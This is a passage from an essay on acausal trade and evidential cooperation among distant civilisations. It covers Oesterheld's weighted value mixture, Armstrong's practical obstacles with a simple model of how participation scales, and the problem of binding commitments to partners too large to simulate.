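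Oesterheld concludes that all the cooperating civilisations should promote the same weighted mixture of all their values. The wilderness-lovers would look for the values in that mixture that they could promote most efficiently from where they are. They might help a civilisation that could never do anything for them, because those who can help them may be reasoning in the same way. So cooperation doesn't require pairs of civilisations that benefit each other.

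Cooperators don't have to identify cheats individually. A commenter on Critch's essay *acausal normalcy* notes that in evidential cooperation, anyone who tries to exploit the arrangement automatically drops out of the set of partners. A civilisation that would defect doesn't make decisions the same way the cooperators do, so they gain nothing by helping it.

Soares's box of gas shows why statistics are much easier to get than identities. Nearly every plausible arrangement of the molecules is wrong in detail, but nearly all of them give the right pressure and temperature. Similarly, a civilisation might simulate 10,000 histories that never happened and still learn roughly how common the love of music is. If the sample is fair, the estimate will usually be within one percentage point of the truth, however many civilisations exist. At 10³⁵ operations per history, this takes 10³⁹ operations,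 or about a thousandth of a second on Bostrom's planet-sized computer.

Mistakes also do less damage. If music-lovers are only half as common as the wilderness-lovers think, a planet devoted to music benefits about half as many civilisations as they expected. Something done for a single civilisation is entirely wasted if that civilisation doesn't exist.

The wilderness-lovers would still have several things to estimate:

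- What the cooperators value. Their values may differ from those of civilisations in general, since only some civilisations will accept this reasoning.
- Whether they care about distant places. Concert halls in an unreachable galaxy do nothing for a civilisation that cares only about the music it can hear.
- How strongly decisions are correlated. Oesterheld discusses whether the correlation might exist only between near-copies, and whether it might even be negative for some agents.

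To estimate what distant agents value, Oesterheld suggests studying how biological and cultural evolution shape what creatures care about, though he claims only that this gives "at least weak evidence". One's own values are also evidence. A civilisation that loves wilderness is much more likely to be in a universe where one civilisation in ten loves it than in one where only one in a million does. But this is a sample of one, and even a civilisation with very unusual values would observe those values in itself.

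Until we have better estimates, Oesterheld recommends policies that many value systems could accept, such as encouraging ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He also wants to ensure that our descendants cooperate in this way, because they should be better at working out what distant agents want.

Some critics think that possible values are too varied for trade between distant agents to work. If there are vastly more possible goals than anyone could list, each gets almost no weight in the mixture, and giving up even an atom for the others would not be worthwhile. Defenders answer that a trader can ignore most of these goals. It can leave out any that nobody in its region could satisfy, and it can look for outcomes that many different agents would accept as good enough. Whether enough values overlap depends on what evolution produces, and we have only the Earth to study.

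Some authors extend the argument to every mathematically possible universe, but nobody has found an objective way to decide how much weight each one deserves. An agent can therefore justify almost any gift by putting more weight on universes whose inhabitants would want it and give something in return. This objection is much weaker for distant parts of our own universe, where physics supplies at least some of the probabilities. Causal decision theorists reject the argument in either case.

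### Armstrong's practical obstacles

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the aestivation hypothesis, concluded that most of the problems with acausal trade were practical, though he had expected subtle theoretical ones when he began to study it. If every agent is unusual in its own way, working out which ones exist may be almost impossible. Those that exist may have incompatible goals, or different ideas of a fair division, and some may try extortion. Many may have makers who designed them not to trade this way.

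These obstacles reinforce each other through what Armstrong calls a double decrease. When fewer agents take part, each participant also gains less from the arrangement and so gives less. To see how fast this reduces trade, suppose that *n* agents decide alike and each gives an amount *x*. Every gift is worth *bx* to each of the others, and giving *x* costs *x*²/2, because an agent gives up its least useful resources first. Each agent's net gain is

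*b*(*n* − 1)*x* − *x*²/2,

which is largest when *x* = *b*(*n* − 1). The total amount given is then *bn*(*n* − 1). If *n* is large and half the agents drop out, the rest give half as much each, and the total falls to about a quarter. The effect also works in the other direction, so doubling the membership roughly quadruples the total.

Armstrong also considers a bargain among all the agents that could exist, made as if none of them yet knew whether it would exist. They would all promote a single mixture of everyone's goals. But an agent that already exists may see no reason to honour a deal that gives it nothing. The agents would also have to agree on how likely each of them was to exist, and they might spend a great deal of effort avoiding deals with logically impossible agents.

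He still thinks a lot of trade might take place, because there could be so many potential partners that even a tiny share of them would be enough. But he warns that the partners in such a trade exist only in the trader's head, so the trader's biases can easily distort its picture of them. The wilderness-lovers, for example, might imagine music-lovers who are conveniently generous.

### Partners too large to model

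A civilisation with a planet-sized computer can't emulate one that uses the output of a whole galaxy, even if it has guessed the right starting conditions. But the larger civilisation was probably small once, so the smaller one might be able to model its early stages, which could make a deal possible.

1. While it is still small, the future giant commits itself to repaying anyone who helps it in a certain way.
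2. The medium-sized civilisation simulates that early period, sees the commitment and gives up a planet.
3. The giant grows large enough to simulate the medium-sized civilisation, confirms that it gave up the planet, and repays it.

The second step could take only about 10³⁵ operations per candidate history, however large the giant later becomes. But the commitment has to last. Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment to Matolcsi, who wants people today to promise that their descendants will devote resources to his simulations. Dai compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, and said the adult would ignore it. Matolcsi thought an adult probably would keep a vow to spend one hundred-millionth of the fortune on them. Dai answered that even this could seem like a lot to descendants who value every extra planet as much as the last.

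A young civilisation that *could* bind its descendants might regret it, because it would be making permanent promises when it understood least. The programmer Buck Shlegeris advised Matolcsi to promise only to think the plan through later and carry it out if it still seemed good. That is prudent, but it gives the smaller partner much less to rely on.

Instead of modelling the whole giant, the smaller civilisation could look for a simple rule that both might agree to follow. A short rule about when to give up a planet has the same result whoever works it out. This resembles cooperation by proof, except that neither side can read the other's program. The smaller civilisation can work out what the rule requires, but not whether the giant follows it. Because the giant is unreachable, the smaller civilisation can't test it with a small deal first, as people do with new business partners, and has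 to rely on an estimate of how often giants keep to such rules.
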